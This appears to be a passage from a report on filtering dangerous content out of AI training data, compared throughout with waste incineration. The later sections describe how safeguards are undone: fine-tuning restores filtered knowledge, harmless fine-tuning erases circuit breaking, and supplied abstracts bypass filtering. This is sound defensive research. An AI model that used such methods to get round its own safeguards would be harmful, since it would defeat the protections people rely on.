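Human reviewers also differ in how much they catch. *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* had 30 reviewers assess the same medical cases for harm caused by treatment, and estimated that the least sensitive reviewer recognised 6 per cent of the true cases and the most sensitive 93 per cent. Pooling their verdicts worked well, and when at least 14 of the 30 saw harm, the probability that it was real exceeded 99 per cent. However, having 30 people read each of 300,000 documents would take nine million readings.

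Checkers also raise false alarms, which swamp a rare hazard. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the relation between the rate that a judge reports and the true rate. If t is the share of harmless documents that the judge correctly passes, then

reported rate = s × true rate + (1 − t)(1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

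true rate = (reported rate + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

A judge with s at 95 per cent and t at 99.9 per cent, screening 300,000 documents with a true hazard rate of 1 in 100,000, would flag about three hazards and 300 harmless documents. The formula can correct for this only if the developer knows t very accurately. An error of 0.01 percentage points in t shifts the estimate by about 1 in 10,000, ten times the true rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as it is with a poor judge.

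Experts can reread the 303 flagged documents in a few days and discard most of the false alarms, but they will not see the hazards that the judge passed. How many it passes depends on how well it detects hazards that the filter has already missed, which are likely to be harder than average to detect. A judge built like the filter may miss nearly all of them. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that the company is deploying more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules and using AI to help measure how much violating content remains. If the tools for both jobs share weaknesses, the measured figure will be too low.

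### Recall on unfamiliar material

Many developers measure recall on a labelled test set instead of searching the text that passed the filter. The recall they measure may not hold for other material.

O'Brien and colleagues' first filter flagged any document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on dangerous biology. Its recall in testing was 98 per cent, but the test used the same collection of papers that had supplied the terms. The researchers recognised that filters developed on such papers might do worse on other kinds of text, so they widened the test by having a model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and by adding real web pages that another model had labelled.

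However, the term list had already flagged all of those web pages, so they could not reveal any misses. Adding them raised the measured recall from 98.02 to 98.21 per cent. The test therefore shows that the list rarely misses papers like those it came from, or rewritten versions of them. How often it misses dangerous biology on ordinary web pages remains unknown.

With the filter unchanged, error rates on harmless text varied greatly between collections. The published test figures imply that the list flagged more than half of the harmless documents in the test set, many of which were biology papers. In the training text, it flagged only 8.4 per cent of all documents.

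Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) describe a filter that did well in testing but failed on real text in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Because they had no labelled documents about weapons, they had a model answer dangerous and harmless science questions and used the answers as test documents. Their best classifier scored 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. But adding it as a second step in filtering real pretraining text slightly increased what the resulting model knew about weapons. They suspect that real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones. They also reviewed samples of flagged documents by hand and found them correctly flagged, but this checks only precision, since it cannot detect harmful documents that the filter missed.

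A stream of material can also change after testing. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to build a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. In a test on hundreds of synthetic prompts, it detected 94.8 per cent of the dangerous prompts and raised no false alarms. Even if 300 of the prompts were harmless, having no false alarms would rule out only false positive rates above 1 per cent, by the rule of three. Once the classifier was in use, events in the Middle East led more people to discuss nuclear weapons, and it flagged some conversations that were only about the news.

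Language is a more basic limit. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that the English-language filter in a widely used web-text pipeline keeps only 28.2 per cent of the data. O'Brien and colleagues used a corpus from that pipeline, so their 98 per cent figure applies only to English. An English term list may still catch a Chinese paper that leaves virus names in Latin letters, but it will miss translated terms. The loss of recall could be large, and an English test set cannot measure it. Casper and colleagues list the web's many languages among the reasons filtering at scale is hard.

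Filters also cover subjects unevenly. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 models that screen for unsafe content across eight domains, including social media, and found that each did better in some domains than in others. Each model performed fairly consistently within a domain, so a good result on one kind of social media post is some evidence of how well the model will do on another kind, but weak evidence of how well it will do in a different domain.

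### Two filters with the same blind spot

Developers can try to make up for one filter's misses by adding another. If a document goes out whenever either filter flags it, the share of the hazard that survives is

share missed by both = share missed by A × share of A's misses that B also misses

If filters A and B each have 90 per cent recall and their misses are independent, B catches 90 per cent of what A misses, and 1 per cent of the hazard gets through both. In the example corpus that is 5 million tokens, the same amount that a single filter with 99 per cent recall would leave.

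Now suppose that 8 per cent of the hazardous text is in a language that neither filter can handle. Each filter still has 90 per cent recall, because it misses this 8 per cent and another 2 per cent at random. Together, the filters miss all of the text in that language and almost none of the rest, so about 8 per cent of the hazard survives. That is 40 million tokens, eight times the estimate based on independence. A third filter with the same weakness would hardly change the figure.

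In waste sorting, a second magnet does not catch the aluminium canister that the first one missed, but a worker watching the belt might. Two text filters are more likely to miss the same documents, since they may learn from the same labelled papers or the same model's judgements. Chen and colleagues tried flagging documents with a list of dangerous names alongside their main classifier and found no consistent benefit. They think the classifier was already catching most of what the list could find. A developer can check whether two filters are independent by running the second on hazards that the first is known to have missed, but has to find those hazards first.

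In the two-stage system of O'Brien and colleagues, a term list passes suspicious documents to a classifier, and the system removes a document only if both flag it. This protects harmless text, and in a later batch of training data it cut the share of documents removed from 9.36 to 4.96 per cent, but O'Brien and colleagues accept that it also lets more dangerous documents through. If two filters each had 90 per cent recall and made independent errors, requiring both to agree would catch only 81 per cent of dangerous documents. Adding a stage can therefore raise or lower recall, depending on whether the system removes documents that either filter flags or only those that both flag.

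### What the filter is meant to find

All these formulas depend on someone being able to identify the hazardous items. A battery is hazardous no matter who handles it, but the danger of a dual-use text can depend on what its reader already knows. Instructions for growing a bacterium may contain nothing new to a trained microbiologist but give a novice a missing step. Two papers may also be harmless separately but dangerous together, for example if one describes a change to a microbe and the other describes how to make that change. A filter that scores one document at a time can score both correctly and still let the combination through.

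Dangerous text may also be a small part of an otherwise harmless document. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that the early language model GPT-2 learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents. Counting documents would have put the amount of French close to zero. The residual rate therefore depends on whether the developer counts documents or tokens.

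The residual rate also depends on how the developer defines the material to be removed. YouTube's measured rate of violating views rose slightly in 2025 because the company had tightened its rules on online gambling, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Glarou and Jaggi's definition of medicine includes virology and anatomy but leaves out psychiatry, epidemiology and pregnancy, so their 99 per cent recall does not cover those subjects. They measured that recall against labels from a language model, which scored 0.89 on F1 when compared with their own labels for 300 documents.

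Labellers working from the same instructions often disagree. *DisaBench* (2026) asked four people to mark AI responses as harmful or safe to disabled people, and they disagreed on 27 per cent of the 525 cases. Their average agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Responses labelled harmful made up 17.5 per cent of the undisputed cases, and 23.6 per cent of all cases after a fifth person settled the disputes. AI labellers also disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that any two of the models it compared disagreed on the safety labels for 10 to 20 per cent of samples, and argues that people would probably disagree more.

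Much of this disagreement is about degree. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that labellers disagreed about 48.7 per cent of 15,383 social media posts, mostly over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) found that when labellers disagreed, they were usually one step apart on a four-point scale of harm, and they seldom disagreed about whether a prompt was harmful at all. Labellers for *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety filters in Southeast Asian languages, agreed strongly on safe and harmful items but much less on those in its middle category, "sensitive". Labels for obvious hazards may therefore be fairly reliable. But if labellers dispute even 1 per cent of the text that passed, a residual rate of 1 in 100,000 depends more on whose labels the developer used than on the filter.

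Specialists can better define what counts as dangerous, but may be unable to share what they know. The nuclear agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs prepared at a classification level low enough to share, and Anthropic could not give the agency its users' conversations. They tested the classifier on synthetic prompts, which let them avoid exposing either side's confidential information. The resulting detection rate measures how well the classifier finds the kinds of content the agency could disclose.

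Researchers outside such partnerships usually study a proxy. Rathi and Radford chose medicine because they could not afford to train models large enough to show measurable dangerous abilities. O'Brien and colleagues used biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. This let them be relatively open about their data and results, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, the research group behind much of the work.

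The two proxies support different conclusions. Medical text is common and has a distinctive vocabulary, both of which help a classifier learn to recognize it. A low residual rate for medicine shows that filtering can work on a large body of knowledge, but it doesn't measure the rate for weapons text, which is rarer and may be disguised. The biology proxy is much closer to the real hazard. A filter that removes all the text around a dangerous subject will probably also remove dangerous documents that use the same terms. But it may miss a dangerous document written in plain words or filed under another subject, and a test that uses only proxy documents would not detect this.

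## Hazards that enter with the material and hazards that form inside

Recall and residual rate describe hazards already in the material when it reaches the filter. Other hazards form inside the process from ingredients that are harmless on their own, and even a filter with perfect recall would let those ingredients through.

Mercury enters with the waste, and since burning cannot destroy it, whatever goes in must eventually come out:

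mercury in the waste = mercury in the stack gas + mercury in the ash + mercury in the cleaning residues

If a household keeps a gram of mercury out of the bin, the incinerator's outputs contain one gram less, whether in the stack gas or the residues. *Energy-from-Waste and Dioxin Emission Control* (Venezia, Van Brunt and colleagues, 2010) reproduces EPA estimates that mercury emissions from US municipal waste burners fell from 56.7 tons in 1990 to 3.7 tons in 2005. These figures count only stack emissions, so part of the fall may be mercury that gas cleaning moved into the residues.

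Dioxins need a different equation, because a plant both destroys and creates them:

dioxin leaving the plant = dioxin in the waste − dioxin destroyed + dioxin formed

A sorter can lower the first term on the right directly, but it can lower the last term only by removing substances that dioxin forms from or that help it form.

### How dioxins form as the gas cools

Dioxins and the closely related furans, which most studies count together, are a family of 210 compounds. Each has two carbon rings linked through oxygen, with chlorine atoms attached.

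Environment Australia's *Incineration and Dioxins* (1999), a research review for the Australian government, traces dioxins through 11 German plants built before 1990. Each tonne of waste brought in about 90 micrograms, weighted by toxicity. The furnaces destroyed most of this. About 12 micrograms came out in the bottom ash and its cooling water, and 7 in the hot gas. Another 192 micrograms formed as the gas cooled. The plants put out about 211 micrograms per tonne, 2.3 times what they took in. Most of it was in the dust and other residues from gas cleaning, and 25 micrograms went up the stack.

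Sorting every trace of dioxin out of that waste could have prevented at most the 19 micrograms that came out of the furnace, or 9 per cent of the total, unless it also removed what the other 192 micrograms formed from.

The process starts with the chlorine in plastics, paper and salty food. Most of it turns into hydrogen chloride gas in the furnace. If the waste burns incompletely, soot and ring-shaped molecules such as chlorophenols also leave the furnace. Fly ash carries the soot and traces of copper and iron into cooler parts of the plant.

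Dioxins form most readily on this ash between about 200 and 400 °C. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Insights into the Occurrence, Conversion, and Control of Polychlorinated Dibenzo-p-Dioxins/Dibenzofurans*, describe how copper drives the reaction. Copper chloride passes chlorine to the carbon in the ash and is left with less chlorine itself. Oxygen and chlorine from the gas then restore it, so the same copper atom can act again and again. Much of the chlorine comes from hydrogen chloride, which reacts with oxygen on the copper:

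4 HCl + O₂ → 2 Cl₂ + 2 H₂O

Oxygen breaks up the soot and frees chlorinated rings, some of which become dioxins. Chemists call this route de novo synthesis. In a second route, chlorophenols and similar molecules settle on the ash and join in pairs. A third takes place in the gas itself above 600 °C and usually contributes little. Xu and colleagues consider de novo synthesis the main source in a municipal plant that is running steadily. Environment Australia cites estimates of the ratio between the second route and de novo synthesis that range from 0.03 to 211, so it was far from settled in the 1990s which of the two produced more dioxins.

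Operators can interrupt dioxin formation at several points. Complete burning leaves less soot and fewer chlorophenols, and cooling the gas to below 200 °C within a second gives dioxins little time to form. Emissions also vary greatly with how the plant is running. *Emission characteristics and vapour/particulate phase distributions of PCDD/F* reports between 0.40 and 18.03 nanograms per cubic metre from a hazardous-waste incinerator around start-up and shut-down. The higher figure is more than 1,100 times the 0.016 recorded in the plant's annual monitoring. Environment Australia estimates that a modern plant that also heat-treats its fly ash releases about 14 micrograms of dioxin for every 90 it takes in, so it destroys more dioxin than it creates.

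### Taking out the chlorine

Chlorine has attracted the most attention of the ingredients, because every dioxin molecule contains it and some of it enters the waste in a recognisable material, PVC. According to Venezia and colleagues, PVC makes up about 1 per cent of US municipal waste and supplies about half of the chlorine in that waste.

A tonne of waste contains roughly 6 kilograms of chlorine. By Environment Australia's rule of thumb for converting toxicity-weighted figures, the dioxins that formed in the old German plants weighed about 10 milligrams per tonne of waste, and roughly half of that weight was chlorine. The waste therefore held over a million times as much chlorine as the dioxins did. Removing all the PVC would still leave half the chlorine in the waste, over half a million times the amount in the dioxins.

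The amount of chlorine can still matter when there is a surplus, because a higher concentration can speed up a reaction. The dispute is over whether more chlorine still has this effect at the levels found in ordinary waste. One laboratory result in Environment Australia's review suggests that it may not. More hydrogen chloride produced more chlorophenols at low concentrations, but the effect levelled off at higher ones.

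The most direct test is to add chlorinated plastic to the waste in a working incinerator. Rigo, Chandler and Lanier (1996), in *Is There a Meaningful Dioxin:Chlorine Link in Commercial Scale System Flue Gases?*, reviewed several such experiments. A plant in Würzburg, Germany, burned ordinary waste and then waste with 7.5 or 15 per cent added mixed plastics that were one-tenth PVC. The larger addition would more than double the PVC content of waste like that of the US. Neither the amount of dioxin nor the mix of compounds changed. In Sioux Center, Iowa, fuel pellets ranging from plastic-free to plastic-enriched also produced the same dioxin emissions.

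An experiment at Pittsfield, Massachusetts, shows how easy it is to misread such tests. PVC-free waste, ordinary waste and waste with extra PVC all produced similar levels of dioxin. Dioxin did appear to rise with hydrogen chloride, but the crews had also been changing how they ran the incinerator, and Rigo and colleagues found no effect of chlorine after accounting for those changes.

At Hørsholm in Denmark, crews added PVC, salt and lime in a planned sequence, often running three tests in a 12-hour day. The plant had too little time to settle between mixtures, so each reading partly reflected the previous mixture. Rigo and colleagues kept only the first run of each day and again found no effect, though this left them with few runs.

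They also examined more than 1,900 measurements from many kinds of burner. Among 32 hazardous-waste incinerators, 17 showed no relationship between chlorine and dioxin, while dioxin rose with chlorine at five and fell as chlorine rose at another five. Venezia and colleagues later paired 447 dioxin tests at 30 large US plants with measurements of hydrogen chloride taken before gas cleaning. Hydrogen chloride varied fourfold but explained only 0.05 per cent of the variation in dioxin at the stack.

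Pat Costner of Greenpeace drew the opposite conclusion in *Chlorine, Combustion and Dioxins* (2001). It lists more than 45 laboratory and pilot studies, most of which found less dioxin with less chlorine. All 12 of the studies it lists on stoves, engines and open fires found the same, as did some full-scale studies, including one that drew on Denmark's network of municipal incinerators. Costner attributes the negative results to noise, because dioxin readings from a stack can be off by 50 per cent and dioxins that stick to the walls of a plant may come off during a later test.

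Costner also points out that stack gas carries only a small part of the dioxin a plant produces. This is a serious objection to both reviews because neither measured dioxin in the ash, where most of it ended up in the old German plants. Less chlorine could therefore have reduced total dioxin without a noticeable change in the stack gas.

Both sides had an interest in the answer. The Chlorine Chemistry Council and the Vinyl Institute were among the main funders of the work by Rigo and colleagues. The 447-test study had four authors, three of whom worked for Covanta, which runs incinerators. Greenpeace campaigned against PVC. The two sides agree on more than the dispute suggests. *The relationship between chlorine and dioxin emissions from waste combustors*, another paper from Rigo's and Chandler's firms, accepts that dioxins cannot form without chlorine and that, in theory, the amount of dioxin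 formed depends on the amount of chlorine present. Costner allows that combustion conditions may well matter more than chlorine. The scientific question is still unsettled. Xu and colleagues state that more chlorine produces more dioxin, while Environment Australia denies this for efficient plants.

Chlorine probably matters where burning is poor or chlorine is scarce, as in a barrel fire or a laboratory furnace, and probably has too small an effect in a well-run incinerator to distinguish from the effects of other factors. Removing PVC may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as reducing hydrogen chloride. But removing half the chlorine may not halve the dioxin, so sorting is a less reliable way to control dioxin than mercury, which falls by half when a sorter removes half of it.

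### An image model trained on no unsafe images

One way to test whether a hazard enters with the material or forms inside is to remove all of it from the input and see whether any still comes out. An incinerator would emit no mercury if none went in. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on a model that makes pictures from written prompts.

The researchers started with 7.94 million captioned pictures generated by other image models. A classifier called LlavaGuard labelled 96,000 of them, or 1.2 per cent, as unsafe in one of nine categories, which include nudity, violence, weapons and self-harm. The researchers then trained the same model from scratch on four versions of the collection, keeping everything else about the training the same. One version had no unsafe pictures, one was unaltered, and two contained extra copies of the unsafe pictures to raise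 their share to 5 and 9.6 per cent.

Each finished model produced 10,000 pictures, 1,000 from safe prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts, which ask for or invite unsafe content. LlavaGuard judged the results:

| Unsafe share of training pictures | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Unsafe outputs, adversarial prompts | Unsafe outputs, safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
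| 1.2% | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% |

Safe prompts produced unsafe pictures about 1 per cent of the time whatever the training data, which is close to the classifier's own error rate. Filtering clearly reduced the unsafe output from adversarial prompts, but most of it remained. Removing every picture labelled unsafe from the original collection cut unsafe outputs by about a fifth, from 20.6 to 16.6 per cent.

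Friedrich and colleagues summarise the results with a curve, in which p is the percentage of unsafe training pictures:

unsafe outputs (%) = 16.6 + 10.6 × p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

The first term is the floor that remains when p is zero. The second rises steeply at first and then flattens, reaching half its maximum at 1.2 per cent. Cutting unsafe pictures from 9.6 to 5 per cent therefore lowered the total by less than one percentage point, while removing the last 1.2 per cent lowered it by four. A filter that let many unsafe pictures through would achieve very little on a heavily contaminated collection, whereas each gram of mercury removed does about as much good as the one before.

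The share of unsafe pictures also mattered more than their number. When the researchers put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a smaller collection of one million, unsafe outputs rose from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent. A higher share also means that the model is trained on unsafe pictures more often, so the researchers tested that effect separately by training for twice as long on a collection that was 0.6 per cent unsafe. Unsafe outputs barely changed, going from 18.4 to 18.8 per cent. For this kind of hazard, the residual rate is a better guide than the number of missed items.

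### What produces the floor

Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the model composes unsafe pictures from safe parts. A model that has learned to draw people, kitchen knives and red liquid could presumably draw a stabbing without having seen one. If this is right, much of the hazard forms inside the model, as dioxin does in the cooling gas. But the unsafe pictures could also have other sources.

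The filter may have missed some unsafe pictures. Three other classifiers checked the supposedly clean collection, and at least two of them flagged 1.0 per cent of it. Friedrich and colleagues call this far too little to explain the floor, but in their main experiment 1.2 per cent of unsafe pictures was enough to raise the share of unsafe outputs by four percentage points. In a stricter and more convincing test, they removed every picture that any of the four classifiers had flagged, 14.7 per cent of the clean collection, and trained again. Unsafe outputs fell by three points to 13.6 per cent, a drop about as large as a hidden 1 per cent of unsafe pictures might have caused. All four classifiers could have missed the same kinds of picture, but LlavaGuard both screened the training pictures and judged the outputs, so it should have removed most pictures of the kind that it later counted as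 unsafe.

The floor also appeared with real images. A model trained on 1.5 million web images, all of which LlavaGuard had passed as safe, still produced unsafe outputs 23.1 per cent of the time.

Another possible source is the text encoder, a separate network that turns the prompt into numbers for the image model. Its developers trained it earlier on data that did not pass through this filter. Replacing it with SafeCLIP, an encoder trained to suppress unsafe concepts, lowered the floor from 16.6 to 9.6 per cent. Part of this drop came from the change of design, since ordinary CLIP, without the safety training, gave 14.7 per cent. SafeCLIP with the original, unfiltered pictures gave 13.0 per cent unsafe outputs. Changing the encoder alone therefore did more than filtering alone, much as good burning and rapid cooling do more to reduce dioxin than removing PVC does.

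To test whether the original encoder caused the floor, Friedrich and colleagues looked for a pattern in its numbers that separated unsafe prompts from safe ones, and erased it. The share of unsafe outputs was 15.6 per cent before and 16.8 per cent after, a difference within the margin of error. They take this as evidence that the image model itself is responsible, but the test rules out only one simple pattern. The encoder could represent unsafe concepts in many overlapping ways, and the success of SafeCLIP suggests that the encoder is at least partly responsible.

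The classifier may also overstate how often the clean model produces unsafe pictures. Early in training, when the pictures were still crude, it flagged about a third of them, twice as many as at the end, possibly because it mistakes malformed pictures for unsafe ones. The four classifiers' estimates of the clean model's unsafe outputs range from 9.2 to 19.3 per cent, so the model does produce some unsafe pictures, but the rate is uncertain.

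The other explanations account for only part of the floor, which leaves composition as the remaining explanation. Nobody traced a particular unsafe picture back to the safe ones behind it, but two other results fit this explanation. First, nudity and sexual content, for which a model needs to know what something looks like, rose most consistently with the share of unsafe training pictures, while hate and self-harm, which depend more on how ordinary elements fit together, showed no consistent trend. Second, when the researchers fine-tuned the clean model on about 3,000 attractive pictures, all of which the four classifiers had passed, its unsafe outputs rose from 16.6 to 25.3 per cent. Friedrich and colleagues think the model had become better at realistic pictures in general, including unsafe ones.

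These results do not carry over directly to dangerous knowledge, because instructions for making a weapon have to work, whereas a picture of one only has to look right. A language model could assemble a plausible procedure from harmless parts and still get a crucial step wrong.

### Facts that no training document states

Language models can nevertheless learn things that are not stated in any of their training documents. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the evidence is in the training data and not in the prompt. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the idea to Berglund and colleagues, who in 2023 fine-tuned a model on descriptions of fictional chatbots. One description was of a chatbot called Pangolin that speaks German. When asked to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though the fine-tuning data included no examples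 of Pangolin doing so.

In one experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on statements of the distance between an unnamed city and various known cities. The distances identify the city only when combined. The model could then say that the city was Paris and answer questions about it without writing out any reasoning. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complicated patterns.

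Later work found related abilities. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to choose the riskier of two options, and the models could then describe themselves as risky, although no training example had described the models. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to interpret examples of behaviour they see later. It also describes experiments in which models came to rely more on sources whose statements matched the rest of the training data.

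A filter that checks one document at a time would have found nothing to remove in the distance experiment. But the model had already learned a great deal about Paris in pretraining, and only had to identify which city fitted the distances. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations* attributes many results of this kind to fine-tuning that pushes a model towards a general concept. Identifying a familiar concept is easier than constructing a new one, which the model would have to do if a filter had removed a whole subject from its training data. The researchers also chose training examples that all pointed to one answer, whereas clues on the web are scattered among billions of unrelated pages.

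Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether dangerous abilities emerge in practice from filtered data. They add that no theory can yet predict which abilities a leading model will gain from a given set of training data.

### A recipe, a skill and a deduction

Whether a dangerous ability enters a model or forms inside it depends on what the ability consists of. An exact recipe, like mercury in waste, usually has to enter with the material. Its particular quantities and temperatures were found by trial and error and can't be derived from general chemistry. If a developer removes every copy from the training data, including translations and paraphrases, the model is unlikely to produce the recipe under any prompt. But a missed recipe can spread further than missed mercury, because a model that learns it from one surviving document can repeat it to any number of users, while a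 gram of mercury leaves the plant only once.

A skill such as hacking is closer to dioxin, because it can form inside the model from ordinary material. Breaking into a computer takes much the same knowledge of programs and networks as protecting one, and Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence as an unsolved problem for filtering. A developer can remove hacking tutorials, as a plant can remove PVC, but the ingredients of the skill remain in ordinary programming manuals, and a model trained without those as well could not program.

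A model must be able to combine the ingredients of a skill as well as have them, much as dioxin takes more than chlorine to form. A more capable model may manage this where a weaker one fails, so a filter that works for one model could fail for its successor. Friedrich and colleagues saw no such effect when they tripled the size of their image model, whose floor stayed at about 16 per cent, but combining shapes in a picture probably takes less reasoning than planning an attack.

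A conclusion drawn from scattered facts also forms inside the model, though here a filter has a chance of breaking the chain. Suppose that the conclusion needs k separate facts, that each appears in c documents, and that the filter removes each document with probability r. If the removals are independent, the chance that at least one copy of every fact survives is

(1 − r^c)^k

When a chain depends on five facts, each in a single document, a filter that removes 30 per cent of such documents leaves all five facts in place only 17 per cent of the time. If each fact appears in ten documents, all five survive more than 99.99 per cent of the time. The filter can therefore do some good when a necessary fact is rare, such as an unusual measurement in one obscure paper, but it can do almost nothing about facts that are in every textbook. To have a 50 per cent chance of breaking the chain when each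 fact appears in ten documents, the filter would have to remove about 82 per cent of the documents that state any of the five facts, although each document is harmless by itself.

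## Removing dangerous knowledge from training text

Researchers test whether a filter keeps a subject out of a language model by training two models in the same way, one on the full text and one on the same text after the filter has removed documents on that subject. They then quiz both models. This is expensive because each version of the filter requires training a new model from scratch. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI said this cost is why such work is rare in public research, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025).

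### Two filters with very different results

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, or weights. Each model learned from 500 billion tokens of web text and then from 50 billion tokens of a mixture with extra specialist material. Their strong filter removed everything that the term list flagged, including 8.42 per cent of the web documents. The weak filter treated the web text the same way but added the classifier for the later mixture.

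The strong filter therefore discarded about 35 million web documents. The collection that supplied the terms holds only 24,453 papers, so most of the discarded text was probably ordinary biology and medicine. O'Brien and colleagues accepted this because they would rather remove too much than miss something dangerous. Looking up words takes very little computation, and the classifier used about 0.83 per cent as much as training the model. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 specialised chips.

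The quiz was WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions that specialists wrote about the proxy subject. The unfiltered model scored about 50 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues had decided that at this level they would stop putting more resources into training and start comparing filters.

A model that has learned how multiple-choice tests work can score higher than its knowledge warrants, for example by picking the option that looks most like an answer. The researchers therefore also used completion-style questions, which test whether the model rates the right answer as the most likely continuation of the text. The filtered models scored at about chance on these questions, and above chance but below the unfiltered model on ordinary multiple-choice questions. General tests showed no apparent loss outside biology.

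Chen and colleagues got a much smaller effect at Anthropic. Their filter covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they quizzed their models with questions from the same WMDP series. They compared six ways of scoring documents. The most accurate in testing was too expensive to run on all the training text, so they used a much smaller classifier that had scored almost as well. Filtering lowered accuracy on the dangerous questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33 per cent reduction because they count only the part of the score above chance:

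(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

If a model has either learned the answer to a question or guesses at random, the share of answers it has learned is (accuracy − 25) / 75. That share was about 11.6 per cent for the unfiltered model and 7.7 per cent for the filtered one.

The two filters differed most in how much related text they removed. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to keep ordinary chemistry and biology, so they chose a threshold at which no score on their tests of harmless ability fell significantly. O'Brien and colleagues removed text on the surrounding subjects as well. A model that knows general science can rule out some wrong answers to a weapons question without having read about weapons, so it may keep much of its score even if a narrow filter catches every dangerous document. Chen and colleagues' filter may also have missed some dangerous documents. Their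 results do not show which of these happened, since nobody measured how much dangerous text was left.

### Putting the knowledge back

A model's low quiz score is weak protection if a user can easily raise it. O'Brien and colleagues tried to raise it with prompts alone, either by showing the model 16 solved questions first or by starting the prompt with a string of characters that a program had optimised to draw out right answers. The filtered models resisted both methods well, especially on completion-style questions.

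Fine-tuning is a harder test, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do it. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the same 24,453 papers that supplied the term list, for about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Each step adjusts the weights once, after the model reads 16 passages. The models apparently read about 150 million tokens of text twice. The filtered models resisted these attacks better than the alternatives in every case but one, and the researchers put the improvement at more than tenfold. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, have consistently failed within a few hundred steps.

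The exception was an attack that alters the network's internal signals while it answers. It worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed on completion-style ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect it improved the models' test-taking rather than their knowledge of biology.

The amount of text removed helps to explain the resistance to fine-tuning. If the discarded web documents were of average length, the filter removed about 42 billion tokens. The attack put back less than 1 per cent of that amount, although the text it put back was the most relevant. A model that lacks most of the background to a subject probably gains less from specialist papers than one that lacks only the papers.

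The main alternative tested was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that its internal signals become garbled when it starts to process a forbidden subject. Circuit breaking matched or beat filtering on several of the quizzes, but its effect faded quickly when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia articles, as a customer might do without meaning to remove a safeguard. The filtered models' scores did not change, presumably because they had no hidden knowledge for the fine-tuning to uncover.

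An attack of ten thousand steps is still modest. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone able to run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands, and that a few thousand more would cost very little. They expect good data to be harder to obtain, and note that producing the WMDP data sets and tests cost more than $200,000. An attacker would not need the tests, but the papers were a fairly harmless proxy, and text that would teach real weapons work may take more expertise to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure how the effort of collecting such text relates to its effect on a model.

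Filtering gave no protection when the user supplied the missing information. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of 1,000 of the papers. Each question was hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one, because they could still use information they had not been trained on. A model that can search the web might find the same information itself.

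Circuit breaking helped here because it interferes with the model's processing of the subject, wherever the text comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking did not give the answers even when the abstract contained them, and this combination was the most resistant overall when the attacks were used separately. However, no defence withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. Fine-tuning disabled the circuit breaking, and the abstract then supplied the information that filtering had removed.

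These results come from models of a single size that had not been further trained as chat assistants. The models were tested only with fixed questions on one proxy subject. They did not have to plan or troubleshoot laboratory work, which would better show how useful they could be to an attacker.

### Filtering words instead of documents

When a filter works on whole documents, it must either discard useful text along with a few dangerous sentences or keep both. Rathi and Radford avoid this choice by filtering individual tokens. They tried two ways of filtering medical words. In the first, called loss masking, the word stays in the text as context for the words that follow, but the model isn't trained to predict it. In the second, called removal, a blank placeholder also replaces the word in the text.

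To do this, a program has to decide which tokens are medical. "Virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term, so the program must take account of the words on both sides. Rathi and Radford labelled tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an existing language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They selected 600 features that responded to medical topics, marked tokens that strongly activated at least two of them, and extended the marks to neighbouring tokens to capture whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". They then trained a small classifier on these labels, since running the larger model over all the training text would have taken too much compute.

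The researchers first compared the two kinds of filter on models with 521 million parameters, removing between 3 and 50 per cent of the tokens. When both filters reduced a model's performance in medicine by the same amount, filtering tokens reduced its performance in biology less. The researchers then trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters to see how the effect changed with size.

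They express the result as a compute slowdown. A model's loss on medical text measures how badly it predicts that text, and it falls steadily as developers spend more computation on training. The slowdown is

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss

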